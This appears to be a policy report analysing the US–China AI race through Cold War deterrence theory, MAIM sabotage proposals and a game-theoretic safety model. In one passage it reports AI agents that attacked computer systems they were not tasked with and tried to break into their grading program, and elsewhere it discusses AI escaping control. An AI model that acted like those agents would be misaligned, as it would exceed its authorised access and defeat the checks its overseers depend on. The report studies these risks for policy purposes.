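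Life under the Chinese Communist Party today doesn't suggest that v would be as low as 0. More than a billion people live under the party, and hardly anyone thinks they would be better off dead. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* points out that Amodei himself concedes the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from the party's use of AI for repression. AI could make the regime's subjects rich, and a regime with nothing left to fear might relax, though regimes that feel secure have seldom done so. But constant AI surveillance could be much worse than anything people live with now. If a ruler enjoyed cruelty, nobody could stop them from pushing v far below 0.

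Hook would answer that a life without freedom isn't worth living. People can believe this about their own lives, but it is harder to believe about everyone else's, because most people who have lived under tyrannies have wanted to go on living, and many have chosen to have children. Even if they had only got used to their condition, that would be a poor reason for someone else to conclude that they should die.

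Another argument holds that v could be close to 0 even under a fairly mild dictatorship. The end of slavery and the spread of women's rights depended on people being able to attack accepted opinions, and a permanent regime might stop further progress of that kind. If the best possible future is thousands of times better than a comfortable one, a world of well-fed and contented subjects would miss nearly all the value the future could have had.

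The racer's own victory may not pass this test either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that recklessly developed AI could permanently lock in somebody's values, producing what the philosopher William MacAskill calls a "mistopia", even if it avoided every other catastrophe. If a hurried American victory would also forfeit most of the best future, it would be worth far less than 1 on the scale above, and the gap between the two victories would shrink. This standard therefore gives a much stronger reason to handle the transition well than to win the race.

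Permanent domination could be as bad as extinction, but only if life under the regime were nearly worthless, or if freedom mattered so much that nothing else counted. It is much easier to defend the claim that domination would be very bad, perhaps half as bad as extinction, which would still justify taking large risks to prevent it.

Many people who repeated the Cold War slogan "better dead than red" may have meant only that losing was worse than *risking* nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang interpret the slogan this way in a 2025 paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, and fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

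### Premise 4: racing makes defeat less likely

Hook called it "patently absurd" to think that the only alternatives were nuclear war and surrender. He expected the balance of terror to last until both sides could disarm under inspection, and warned that if the West disarmed alone, it might end up "both Red and Dead". Another contributor to the same symposium, *The Cold War and the West* (1962), dismissed both slogans while there were still other ways to avoid the choice. Supporters of racing think there are fewer ways to avoid it with AI.

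In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind permanently, so each side would be tempted to break the treaty and would expect the other to do the same. He also thought China could catch up, partly because it had built roughly as much new electricity capacity over the previous decade as the United States has in total. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) defends President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins.

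Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that a country's decision to race affects what its rival does. If the United States races, Chinese leaders have more reason to fear an American victory and less reason to believe that both sides could hold back. By racing because it believes China will, the United States can therefore cause China to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they think no actor is certain to do so.

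ABC News's report that China is already racing for a decisive advantage is disputed. Rendall and colleagues find that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and that neither country has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted the story of a race almost by themselves. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said on Interesting Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026) that it is hard to call it a race when the two countries want such different things from AI. These accounts may be compatible, since China could badly want an advantage in factories, drones and exports without racing to build superintelligence.

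In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that the Chinese Communist Party had not yet recognized AI's importance, but would as AI became more impressive. He could still be right, since Chinese leaders can read the same test results as everyone else. If so, the best policy depends on what would convince them, and an American crash program seems at least as likely to do that as a slow one.

A large American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a similar gamble would be more likely if one side could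 see that the other had begun an intelligence explosion.

Slowing down may also sacrifice less than supporters of racing assume. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than being a few months ahead in research. As AI improves, computing power can increasingly replace researchers, engineers and soldiers, so a country could give up some months of research progress and keep most of its advantage. Parrack considers several ways this could fail, such as export controls on chips breaking down, or China pooling its computing power when the United States couldn't. In Bauschard's summary, Amodei sets a tighter limit and thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects.

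### Premise 5: the racer would control what it builds

A lead can be good for safety. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that a country two years ahead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its AI is safe, whereas a country two months ahead would have no margin. Faster progress might also help, because researchers learn more about controlling powerful AI when they have powerful AI to study, and the systems themselves could do some of the research.

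But a lead only helps if the leader is willing to give some of it up for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would have the right goals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of tests, which are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping after a bad result. They also note that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to work on each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it, so they have done less safety work by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

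The events of 2026 have made this premise harder to believe. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

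Bauschard accuses Amodei of a contradiction, because he warns that AI could escape human control but then treats it as an obedient weapon when he turns to China. This isn't quite fair. In the passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the risk of losing control, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies. These are two separate dangers, doom and defeat. The better criticism is that Amodei describes American companies as "carefully preventing" the same risks, in an essay whose main point is that they need to slow down in order to do so. (The belief that one's own AI would be safer is common on every side of the race.)

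All five premises are also hard to hold at once, because a more powerful AI is more likely to give its owner decisive power but less likely to stay under its owner's control. A system that is easy to control may be too weak to conquer anyone.

### How bad defeat has to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table of payoffs to show how much their objections change. At first they give each country 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the risks of a race, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage is uncertain. With these changes, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. But if its rival races, it still does better by racing, since it gets 1 instead of 0.

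They mention in a footnote that extinction might be substantially worse than a rival's decisive advantage, but they don't pursue the point, which could change the result. If mutual racing were worth less than 0, a country would do at least as well by holding back, whatever its rival did. So the case their table leaves open depends on how bad defeat is compared with extinction.

Invented probabilities can show how the premises work together. Suppose that if a country holds back, it has a 30% chance of winning safely, its rival has a 60% chance, and doom has a 10% chance. If the country races, these become 45%, 30% and 25%. Racing cuts the chance of the rival's safe victory by 30 percentage points but adds 15 points to the chance of doom. It is therefore worthwhile only if defeat is more than half as bad as doom, so someone should race if their enmity is above 0.5 and hold back if it is lower.

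Now suppose that the rival responds by speeding up, so that racing cuts the rival's chance of a safe victory only from 60% to 50%, while doom still rises from 10% to 25%. Racing then adds 15 percentage points of doom and removes 10 of defeat, so it makes sense only if the country's enmity is above 1.5. Even someone who thinks defeat is exactly as bad as extinction should hold back, because the country's own chance of winning safely falls from 30% to 25%. A person could accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion if racing mostly makes the rival race harder.

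### Choosing death for other people

Even if racing did help, and a government sincerely believed its rival's victory would be as bad as extinction, the government would still be choosing for people who had never agreed.

Roughly four in five people live outside the United States and China. Many of them would prefer one side's victory, but less strongly than Americans or Chinese would. A neutral country might value an American victory at 2, a Chinese victory at −2 and doom at −50. Its enmity toward China would then be 4/52, or about 0.08, so it would accept at most an 8% risk of doom to have America win instead. Player A would accept 33%. If A runs a 30% risk, it may be acting sensibly by its own values while imposing on the neutral country nearly four times the risk that country would accept.

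Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing serves a nation's interests from the claim that it is morally right. If everybody's interests count, the moral claim requires one country's victory to be much better for the whole world, not only for its own citizens. Aschenbrenner would probably say that it is, because a tyrant with superintelligence could rule Brazil and Indonesia as easily as the United States, so a country that stopped the tyrant would also protect neutral countries. He could add that neutral countries had no veto over the war against Hitler.

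Hook used Hitler in the same way. If it was right to fight him, Hook asked, why would it be wicked to resist communism, whose camps were hardly better? He anticipated the objection that people who fought Hitler expected the free world to survive the war, and replied that there was reason to expect it to survive a nuclear war too. That reply may have been defensible in 1962, but someone who accepts a risk of human extinction can't use it, because extinction would leave no free world.

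Future people raise a harder problem because they can't consent to either outcome. If it is good for happy people to come into existence, extinction is an enormous loss because it prevents every life that might have followed, and domination would have to be appalling to be as bad. Some philosophers think instead that nobody is wronged by never being born. On their view, extinction is terrible mainly because it would kill eight billion people, while a permanent tyranny could harm new victims in every generation. The tyranny could then be worse, provided that its victims' lives were so bad that it would have been better for them never to have lived.

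A government can't wait for philosophers to settle this question. If it wrongly accepts domination, the people living under the regime may still be able to resist, and can decide for themselves whether freedom is worth dying for, whereas wrongly accepting extinction would leave nobody to decide anything. How much this difference should count depends on how permanent the tyranny would be, which Russell and Hook disagreed about.

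## What mutually assured destruction assumes, and how far it fits AI

Russell and Hook were arguing about how to live under a balance of terror, which strategists later called mutually assured destruction (MAD). Under MAD, each side can destroy the other even if the other strikes first. MAD is a natural model for a race that everyone could lose, and the Cold War ended without a nuclear war. But MAD only deters players who see mutual destruction as the worst outcome, and an AI race lacks the threat of retaliation that deters nuclear powers.

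### Why a second strike deters

A *second-strike force* consists of nuclear weapons that an enemy can't destroy in a surprise attack, such as missiles on hidden submarines. A country's protection depends on how many of its weapons would survive, so a few well-hidden submarines may make it safer than a thousand missiles in the open would.

Suppose A considers destroying B's weapons in a surprise attack. If enough of them survive, B can destroy A's cities in return, so A does better to leave B alone. B leaves A alone for the same reason. Neither needs to rush to strike during a crisis, because its weapons will still be usable if the other side strikes first.

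Let s be the chance that B's weapons survive and B uses them. A first strike is then worth 10(1 − s) − 50s = 10 − 60s to A, using A's usual values and counting peace as 0. Striking is better for A than peace only if s is below one sixth. If A expects to be defeated unless it strikes, the limit rises to one third, which equals A's enmity. If B's forces are secure, s is close to 1, far above either limit.

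A player whose enmity is above 1 would also keep the peace while peace was available. But if it were about to lose, it would strike even with s at 1, because it would prefer ruin to defeat. MAD therefore restrains only players who consider ruin worse than what they would get by holding back.

Nuclear weapons can give even a weak country strong protection against invasion. James Fearon discusses North Korea in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The country has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Before it had nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Its weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, even though the United States has thousands more.

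### A threat that nobody would want to carry out

Once an attack has destroyed its country, a purely self-interested government would gain nothing by retaliating, and might make things worse for its own survivors. An attacker who knew this might expect no retaliation.

Ordinary anger could make retaliation believable from a player who would never have chosen mutual ruin beforehand, because retaliating after a loss requires only a little spite. Suppose a player with a relative preference of weight k has already suffered a loss of d, while its attacker has won a victory worth 1. Retaliation would turn the attacker's 1 into −d, which raises the player's utility by k(1 + d). If d is 5 and k is only 0.1, that is a gain of 0.6. With d still at 5, the same player would need a k above five sixths to choose shared doom over a harmless defeat.

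A nuclear threat is much harder to believe when the country making it still has something to lose. During the Cold War, the United States promised to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary. But if Soviet tanks had reached Paris, American cities would still have been standing, and a president who used nuclear weapons would have risked their destruction. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that any American president would trade New York for Paris. The threat would have been more convincing from a president who seemed to prefer shared ruin to losing Europe.

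In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a player can strengthen a threat by giving up the ability to back down. In the game of chicken, a driver could throw the steering wheel out of the window in view of the other driver, who then has to swerve or crash. American troops in West Berlin served a similar purpose. They couldn't have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it very hard for a president to stay out of the war. But if both drivers throw away their wheels at once, they crash even though neither wanted to.

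Schelling's other solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government can do something that makes war somewhat more likely, such as sending warships to stop an enemy's ships, instead of threatening certain war. Deliberately raising a shared risk like this is called *brinkmanship*. Suppose A will lose (−10) if it backs down in a crisis, but will get peace (0) if it stands firm and no war breaks out. A can tolerate up to a 20% risk of doom, so it can credibly threaten a 15% chance of doom even though it can't credibly threaten certain doom.

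Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the two sides bid with risk. Before nuclear weapons, war was more like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the result. In an auction, a weaker side that cares more can keep raising its bid. If B values defeat at −25, it can tolerate a 50% risk, so it can push the danger up to 30% and expect A to give way.

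This gives A a reason to pretend that it cares as much as B does. Richard Nixon reportedly wanted North Vietnam to believe that he was capable of anything, which his aide H. R. Haldeman called the "madman theory", but North Vietnam did not give in.

### The doomsday machine and Perimeter

Herman Kahn, a strategist who worked at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme form of commitment in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device, buried deep underground, that could destroy all human life. A computer would set it off automatically if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. No enemy could hope that the president would back down, because the president would no longer have a choice.

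Kahn thought nobody should build the machine. It would be frightening and persuasive but impossible to control, and a single malfunction could kill everyone. He wanted readers to see that a deterrent can be too strong, since the government that makes the threat is always exposed to it too, even when a sensor fails.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a command system called Perimeter that partly resembled it. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders could activate Perimeter in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the military leadership was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but left the launch to the officers.

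The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, which seems absurd if its purpose was to frighten the Americans. But the system may have calmed Soviet leaders. A leader who fears that a first strike will kill everyone able to order retaliation has a reason to launch at the first warning, even though it may be false. If the leader knows that retaliation will happen anyway, he can wait until the warning is confirmed.

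Neither Kahn's machine nor Perimeter requires anyone to want doom. Suppose that two governments both announce that they would rather see the world burn than surrender. One is bluffing and ranks doom last, while the other means it. Both prefer peace to war, so both may install hotlines and guard against accidental launches, and as long as their threats work, outsiders may be unable to tell them apart. The difference appears when a threat has failed and defeat is certain. The first government will then look for a way to back down, and the second won't. (Fidel Castro's 1962 letter to Nikita Khrushchev is a famous and disputed piece of evidence about that situation.)

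Similarly, a government that vows to win the AI race at any cost may only be trying to discourage its rivals.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An unsafe superintelligence would be like Kahn's doomsday machine with its sensors removed. It could kill everyone, but an enemy attack wouldn't trigger it, so it would add the risk of an accident without deterring anyone from attacking. In one respect, though, this danger is a better reason for restraint than the threat of retaliation, because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to carry it out. An attacker can hope that its victim will be too frightened or too decent to retaliate, while a technical failure involves no such choice.

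The larger effect is that a country that holds back loses most of the protection MAD gives it. The table compares A's payoffs in a nuclear standoff, where a first strike has a 95% chance of provoking ruinous retaliation, with its payoffs in the AI race where p is 0.1. It assumes that a nuclear attack by B ruins A whatever A does.

| A's choice | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: hold back | 0 | −50 |
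| Nuclear: strike first | −47 | −50 |
| AI: pause | 0 | −14 |
| AI: race | 4 | −5 |

A never does worse by holding back in the nuclear standoff, but always does better by racing in the AI race. If AI were much deadlier, with p at 0.95, racing alone would be worth −47, the same as a nuclear first strike, and A would prefer to pause if B did. But if B raced, A would still do slightly better by racing (−47.5) than by pausing (−48). A country with a second-strike force can hold back and still give its rival a reason to do the same. A country that merely stops building AI gives its rival no such reason, and an AI accident in the rival country could kill people in both.

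Doom from AI might also come after victory. In a nuclear war, missiles would start to arrive within about half an hour, before an attacker could enjoy any success. The winner of an AI race might have months of new medicines, growing wealth and military superiority before it lost control. Its leaders might take each of those months as evidence that the warnings had been wrong. They might also plan to win first and deal with safety afterwards, which would make sense only if they could still stop the AI then.

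AI development also has no moment that looks like a missile launch. Better systems come out every few months, and most of them go to ordinary customers. A government may cross the dangerous threshold without knowing it, and its rival may see nothing to react to. Sarah Kreps, whose chapter appears in the same volume as Fearon's, thinks the long period of uncertainty before AI matches human abilities is more dangerous than the point when it does, so faster and more open progress could be stabilizing. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is a danger because racers cut corners. Kreps may be right that ambiguity causes miscalculation, but faster progress would reduce the ambiguity only if rivals were open with each other, and a race gives them reasons to keep secrets.

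Soviet leaders knew that hydrogen bombs destroy cities, but the danger from AI is disputed. That danger will hardly restrain a leader who thinks p is 0.01, and leaders who want to race can always find an expert who thinks the risk is small. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026), the journalist Sam Biddle complains that people who warn of extinction remain vague about how a language model could cause it.

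AI developers can also hope to avoid disaster through skill. A nuclear attacker can't do much to make the enemy's submarines less dangerous, but an AI developer can reduce p by being careful. This makes restraint harder if it leads each developer to assume that its own AI will be the safe one, but easier if rivals share what they learn, since one side's safety methods can protect everybody.

AI development also moves slowly compared with a nuclear attack. A president may have only minutes to decide whether a missile warning is real, whereas a government worried about a rival's AI project might have weeks or months to check. A successful AI pause would also leave no weapons on standby, while MAD depends on forces that are always ready, which carries a permanent risk of mistakes. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war were 0.5% each year, it would be about 39% over a century.

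### Could superintelligence defeat a nuclear deterrent?

If nuclear deterrence survives the arrival of superintelligence, the winner of the AI race may not be able to dominate the loser. Fearon doubts that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, because the winner would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or build an almost perfect defense against them.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time, using thousands of pieces of equipment, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. Even if it needed only 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, the chance that all of them would work would be about 37%. A would prefer a strike to peace only if the chance of success were above five sixths. Backups in a real plan would improve the odds, but the defender could reduce them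 by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks or moving its submarines into a large lake.

The defender doesn't need missiles. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and that a desperate state could smuggle in small nuclear weapons the same way. He admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash the people who control the weapons, though losing nuclear deterrence might not be the worst problem then.

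Fearon's argument about what an attacker could know in advance is persuasive, but it is less reassuring about what frightened leaders might believe. According to the editors' summary of another chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that a country might attack because it fears that a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it, even if the rival could never do so. But confidence in nuclear deterrence could make leaders more willing to hold back. If A came to believe that its weapons would still protect it after losing the AI race, it might raise L from −10 to −3, and its enmity would fall from 0.33 to 0.22.

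### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If no threat restrains both sides in an AI race, states could try to create one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. The sabotage might begin with secretly corrupting a training run and escalate to cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centers. Fear of sabotage should lead each state to keep its projects within limits the others can accept.

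*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that sabotage of this kind may be the default, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. The precedents it gives are American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber operations against North Korea's. These are only partly encouraging, because none of the targets could have retaliated with an arsenal like that of China or the United States, and North Korea got nuclear weapons anyway.

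Despite its name, MAIM isn't a form of MAD, because a state acts before its rival has finished building its AI rather than retaliating after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference and say critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the requirements of MAD. A state can sabotage a project without having forces that could survive an attack, and even without admitting responsibility.

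MAIM depends heavily on how states rank the possible outcomes. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney break the argument into steps, using the United States as the leader and China as the follower. China must believe that an American superintelligence would dominate it, and must prefer risking war to letting that happen. The United States must prefer slowing down to risking war with China. If all of this is true, both countries may settle for limits on AI.

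So one state has to be willing to run a risk of war that the other won't. This can happen because the two states are in different positions. Suppose A is the leader and B the follower, with their usual values and a p of 0.1. If A races alone, A gets 4 and B gets −14. If B sabotages A's project, there is a chance x of a ruinous war, worth −50 to each. If there is no war, the sabotage has an even chance of stopping the project for good, which gives both states 0. Otherwise, A carries on as before.

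- B gets −50x − 7(1 − x) from sabotage, which is better than −14 if x is below about 16%.
- A gets −50x + 2(1 − x) from racing, which is worse than stopping at 0 if x is above about 4%.

MAIM therefore works in this example if sabotage carries a risk of war between about 4% and 16%. If the risk is lower, A accepts it and races, and if it is higher, A doesn't believe that B would carry out the sabotage. Neither country prefers doom to defeat, and B's threat is credible only because its enmity is high enough to justify the risk.

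The range disappears if A doesn't trust B to stop as well. If A thinks B will secretly build superintelligence once A gives up, stopping is worth −14 to A instead of 0. A will then keep racing unless the risk of war is above about 31%, which is far more than B would accept. MAIM therefore depends as much on a believable promise of restraint as on a believable threat.

A state with an enmity above 1 would rather have a war than let its rival win, so its threats of sabotage would be entirely credible. But if it thought that stopping meant defeat, the same preference would make it impossible to deter from racing.

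*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains why a state without such an extreme ranking might still attack. Katzke and Futerman accept that an all-out nuclear war could be as bad for China as an American superintelligence. But Chinese leaders might think that a cyberattack, or a limited strike on data centers and chip factories, would probably not start such a war. They would accept a small risk of doom to avoid a large risk of defeat. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, which reliable verification could resolve.

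### Detection and red lines

To sabotage a dangerous project in time, a state has to notice it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. He also worries that it might miss a real breakthrough that came from better algorithms and needed few chips. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

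False alarms could be common even if intelligence agencies were good at their jobs. Suppose a rival is about to cross the line in one month out of twenty. The agencies detect this nine times out of ten, but also raise a false alarm in one quiet month out of ten. About two thirds of their alarms will then be false, because there are so many more quiet months.

AI could also cause false alarms. Biddle cites a CNN story about an American military analyst who used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The incident was unrelated to MAIM, but intelligence about a secret AI project would probably be at least as hard to check as intelligence about a ship's cargo.

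Fear of being attacked by mistake could cause an attack. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side fears that its rival will suspect it of being close to superintelligence and attack, so it concludes that it should attack first. Secure second-strike forces prevent this kind of panic in a nuclear crisis. An AI project has no equivalent, since a destroyed data center can't retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that frightened states might attack each other with or without a doctrine, but this doesn't show that the doctrine helps. It could reduce the danger by leading states to exchange information and agree on limited responses, or increase it by leading them to prepare attacks and treat every ambiguous sign as a reason to launch them.

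States also need a red line, an action that will trigger sabotage. Hendrycks has proposed drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human help. He expects this to take months to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this is about the last moment when anyone could react. Automation also increases gradually, so a developer could advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. This looks like a bigger problem now that AI increasingly helps to build its successors, since it is hard to say when the last human contribution will stop mattering.

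Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. The example is less reassuring for AI, because taking down a power grid is an unmistakable act that a government has to choose, whereas a company could cross a vague line in AI research by continuing the previous month's work.

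MIRI prefers earlier red lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centers. Outsiders could check these limits more easily, but states would also have to give up some useful AI. MIRI also notes that the original proposal is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry it out.

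### Escalation

Sabotage might fail to stop a determined rival. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed but continued. Hendrycks and Khoja think real projects are more fragile, because they depend on enormous data centers that are hard to hide and on chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years.

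Even effective sabotage might not deter states from racing. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having it sabotaged. If the worst that can happen is losing the project, a state may as well race and hope that the sabotage fails. Likewise, in the example with A and B, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by stopping if there is no risk of war.

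Deterrence would therefore have to come from something worse than losing the project, such as attacks on other targets or a serious risk of war. MIRI calls this a shift from *denial*, which makes an action fail, to *punishment*, which harms the state that acts even if its action succeeds. Punishment deters more strongly, but it is more likely to escalate, and states may not believe the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that under a 2018 American policy, a damaging enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. China's leaders could decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

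Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without being decisive. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protecting its data centers, which slows it down. Small attacks can show that the attacker is serious and give both sides time to negotiate before larger ones. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences once it expected its rivals to respond this way. But they concede that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that preventive war is especially plausible if the leading country can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others.

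### From sabotage to resilience

Other researchers draw a different lesson from the Cold War. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of RAND, argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", because nuclear deterrence was stable when neither side could gain by attacking first, and MAIM would make attacking first a policy. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each protects its infrastructure well enough that an attack would achieve little. In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller made a similar case in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* for building systems that can withstand AI-driven conflict, whoever is ahead in the race.

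These proposals are nearly the opposite of MAIM on how well states should protect their data centers. Under MAIM, states should avoid protecting them too well, because a project that nobody can stop would alarm everyone else. Mazarr's plan is for states to hide, disperse and defend them.

Whether it is better to fortify data centers or leave them vulnerable depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects thousands of small advances spread unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one country could seize control. In that case, countries would have little reason to attack a rival's project, and even less if its data centers were well protected. But if automated research produced a sudden leap, a country could use a fortified data center to protect its bid for dominance from attack. The fortifications would not protect that country from an AI that escaped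 control inside the data center, and they would leave other countries with fewer ways to shut the AI down.

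## How enmity lowers safety in models of the race

A country that fears losing an AI race can attack its rival's data centers, but it can also go faster by taking fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues, who introduced the enmity measure e, built their model to study this second option. They found that more enmity always means less safety. More surprisingly, they also found that the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. But they considered only teams that don't prefer doom to defeat, so these results may not hold when e is greater than 1.

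In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins everyone. As before, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e.

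The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops every precaution adds one point to its score. If µ is 10, the teams' capabilities usually differ by several points, so recklessness seldom changes who wins. If µ is 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on recklessness, and the teams take hardly any precautions.

All the teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time, and none can pause. Their choices depend on what they know about each other.

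### No team knows any capability

Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the state of AI research in 2013. People knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Since every team is in the same position, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

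- The benefit is a better chance of winning, which rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so each defeat that it turns into a victory gains it se. The total benefit is ε × se/µ.
- The cost is that its AI is less likely to work in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those have probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n.

In equilibrium the two are equal, which gives a safety level of s = µ/(en). If this exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety. Enmity, e, affects only the benefit, because it makes winning more valuable compared with losing. When the teams choose less than full safety, doubling enmity halves the safety level.

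If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both choose full safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and its AI works 90% of the time, so its payoff rises to about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut. They reach equilibrium when both set safety at 0.5. Each then has a payoff of 0.25, and a team that cut further to 0.4 would get slightly less. Each team's chance of winning is still even, but its payoff is half what it was at full safety.

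### Each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability, x, but nobody else's chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of e = 1, a strong team with x = 0.8 chooses a safety of 0.4, and a weak one with x = 0.2 chooses 0.1. The weak team takes more risk because its lack of safety hurts it only if it wins, and it will probably lose.

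The stronger team still wins, because the weaker one never cuts safety enough to overtake it. The most dangerous races are therefore those in which every team is weak.

With two teams and µ = 1, the formula puts the risk of disaster at about one third even when enmity, e, is barely above 0. The weakest teams cut corners on safety because they have almost nothing to lose. Slightly stronger teams cut corners to stay ahead of them, and so on up to the strongest. When teams don't know their own capability, none of them knows that it is weak, and two teams choose full safety until e passes 0.5.

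### Every team knows every capability

Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety of s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a little less than s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1, because this is the safest it can be without being overtaken.

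If the leader's capability is 0.7, the second team's is 0.5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4. The second team chooses a safety of 0.2 and would gain nothing by going lower. The leader can be more careful when its lead is larger, and both teams' safety falls to zero when they are evenly matched.

The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams with µ = 1. The rows up to e = 1 come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, and the rows above 1 are this report's own calculation.

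| Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (players A and B) | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
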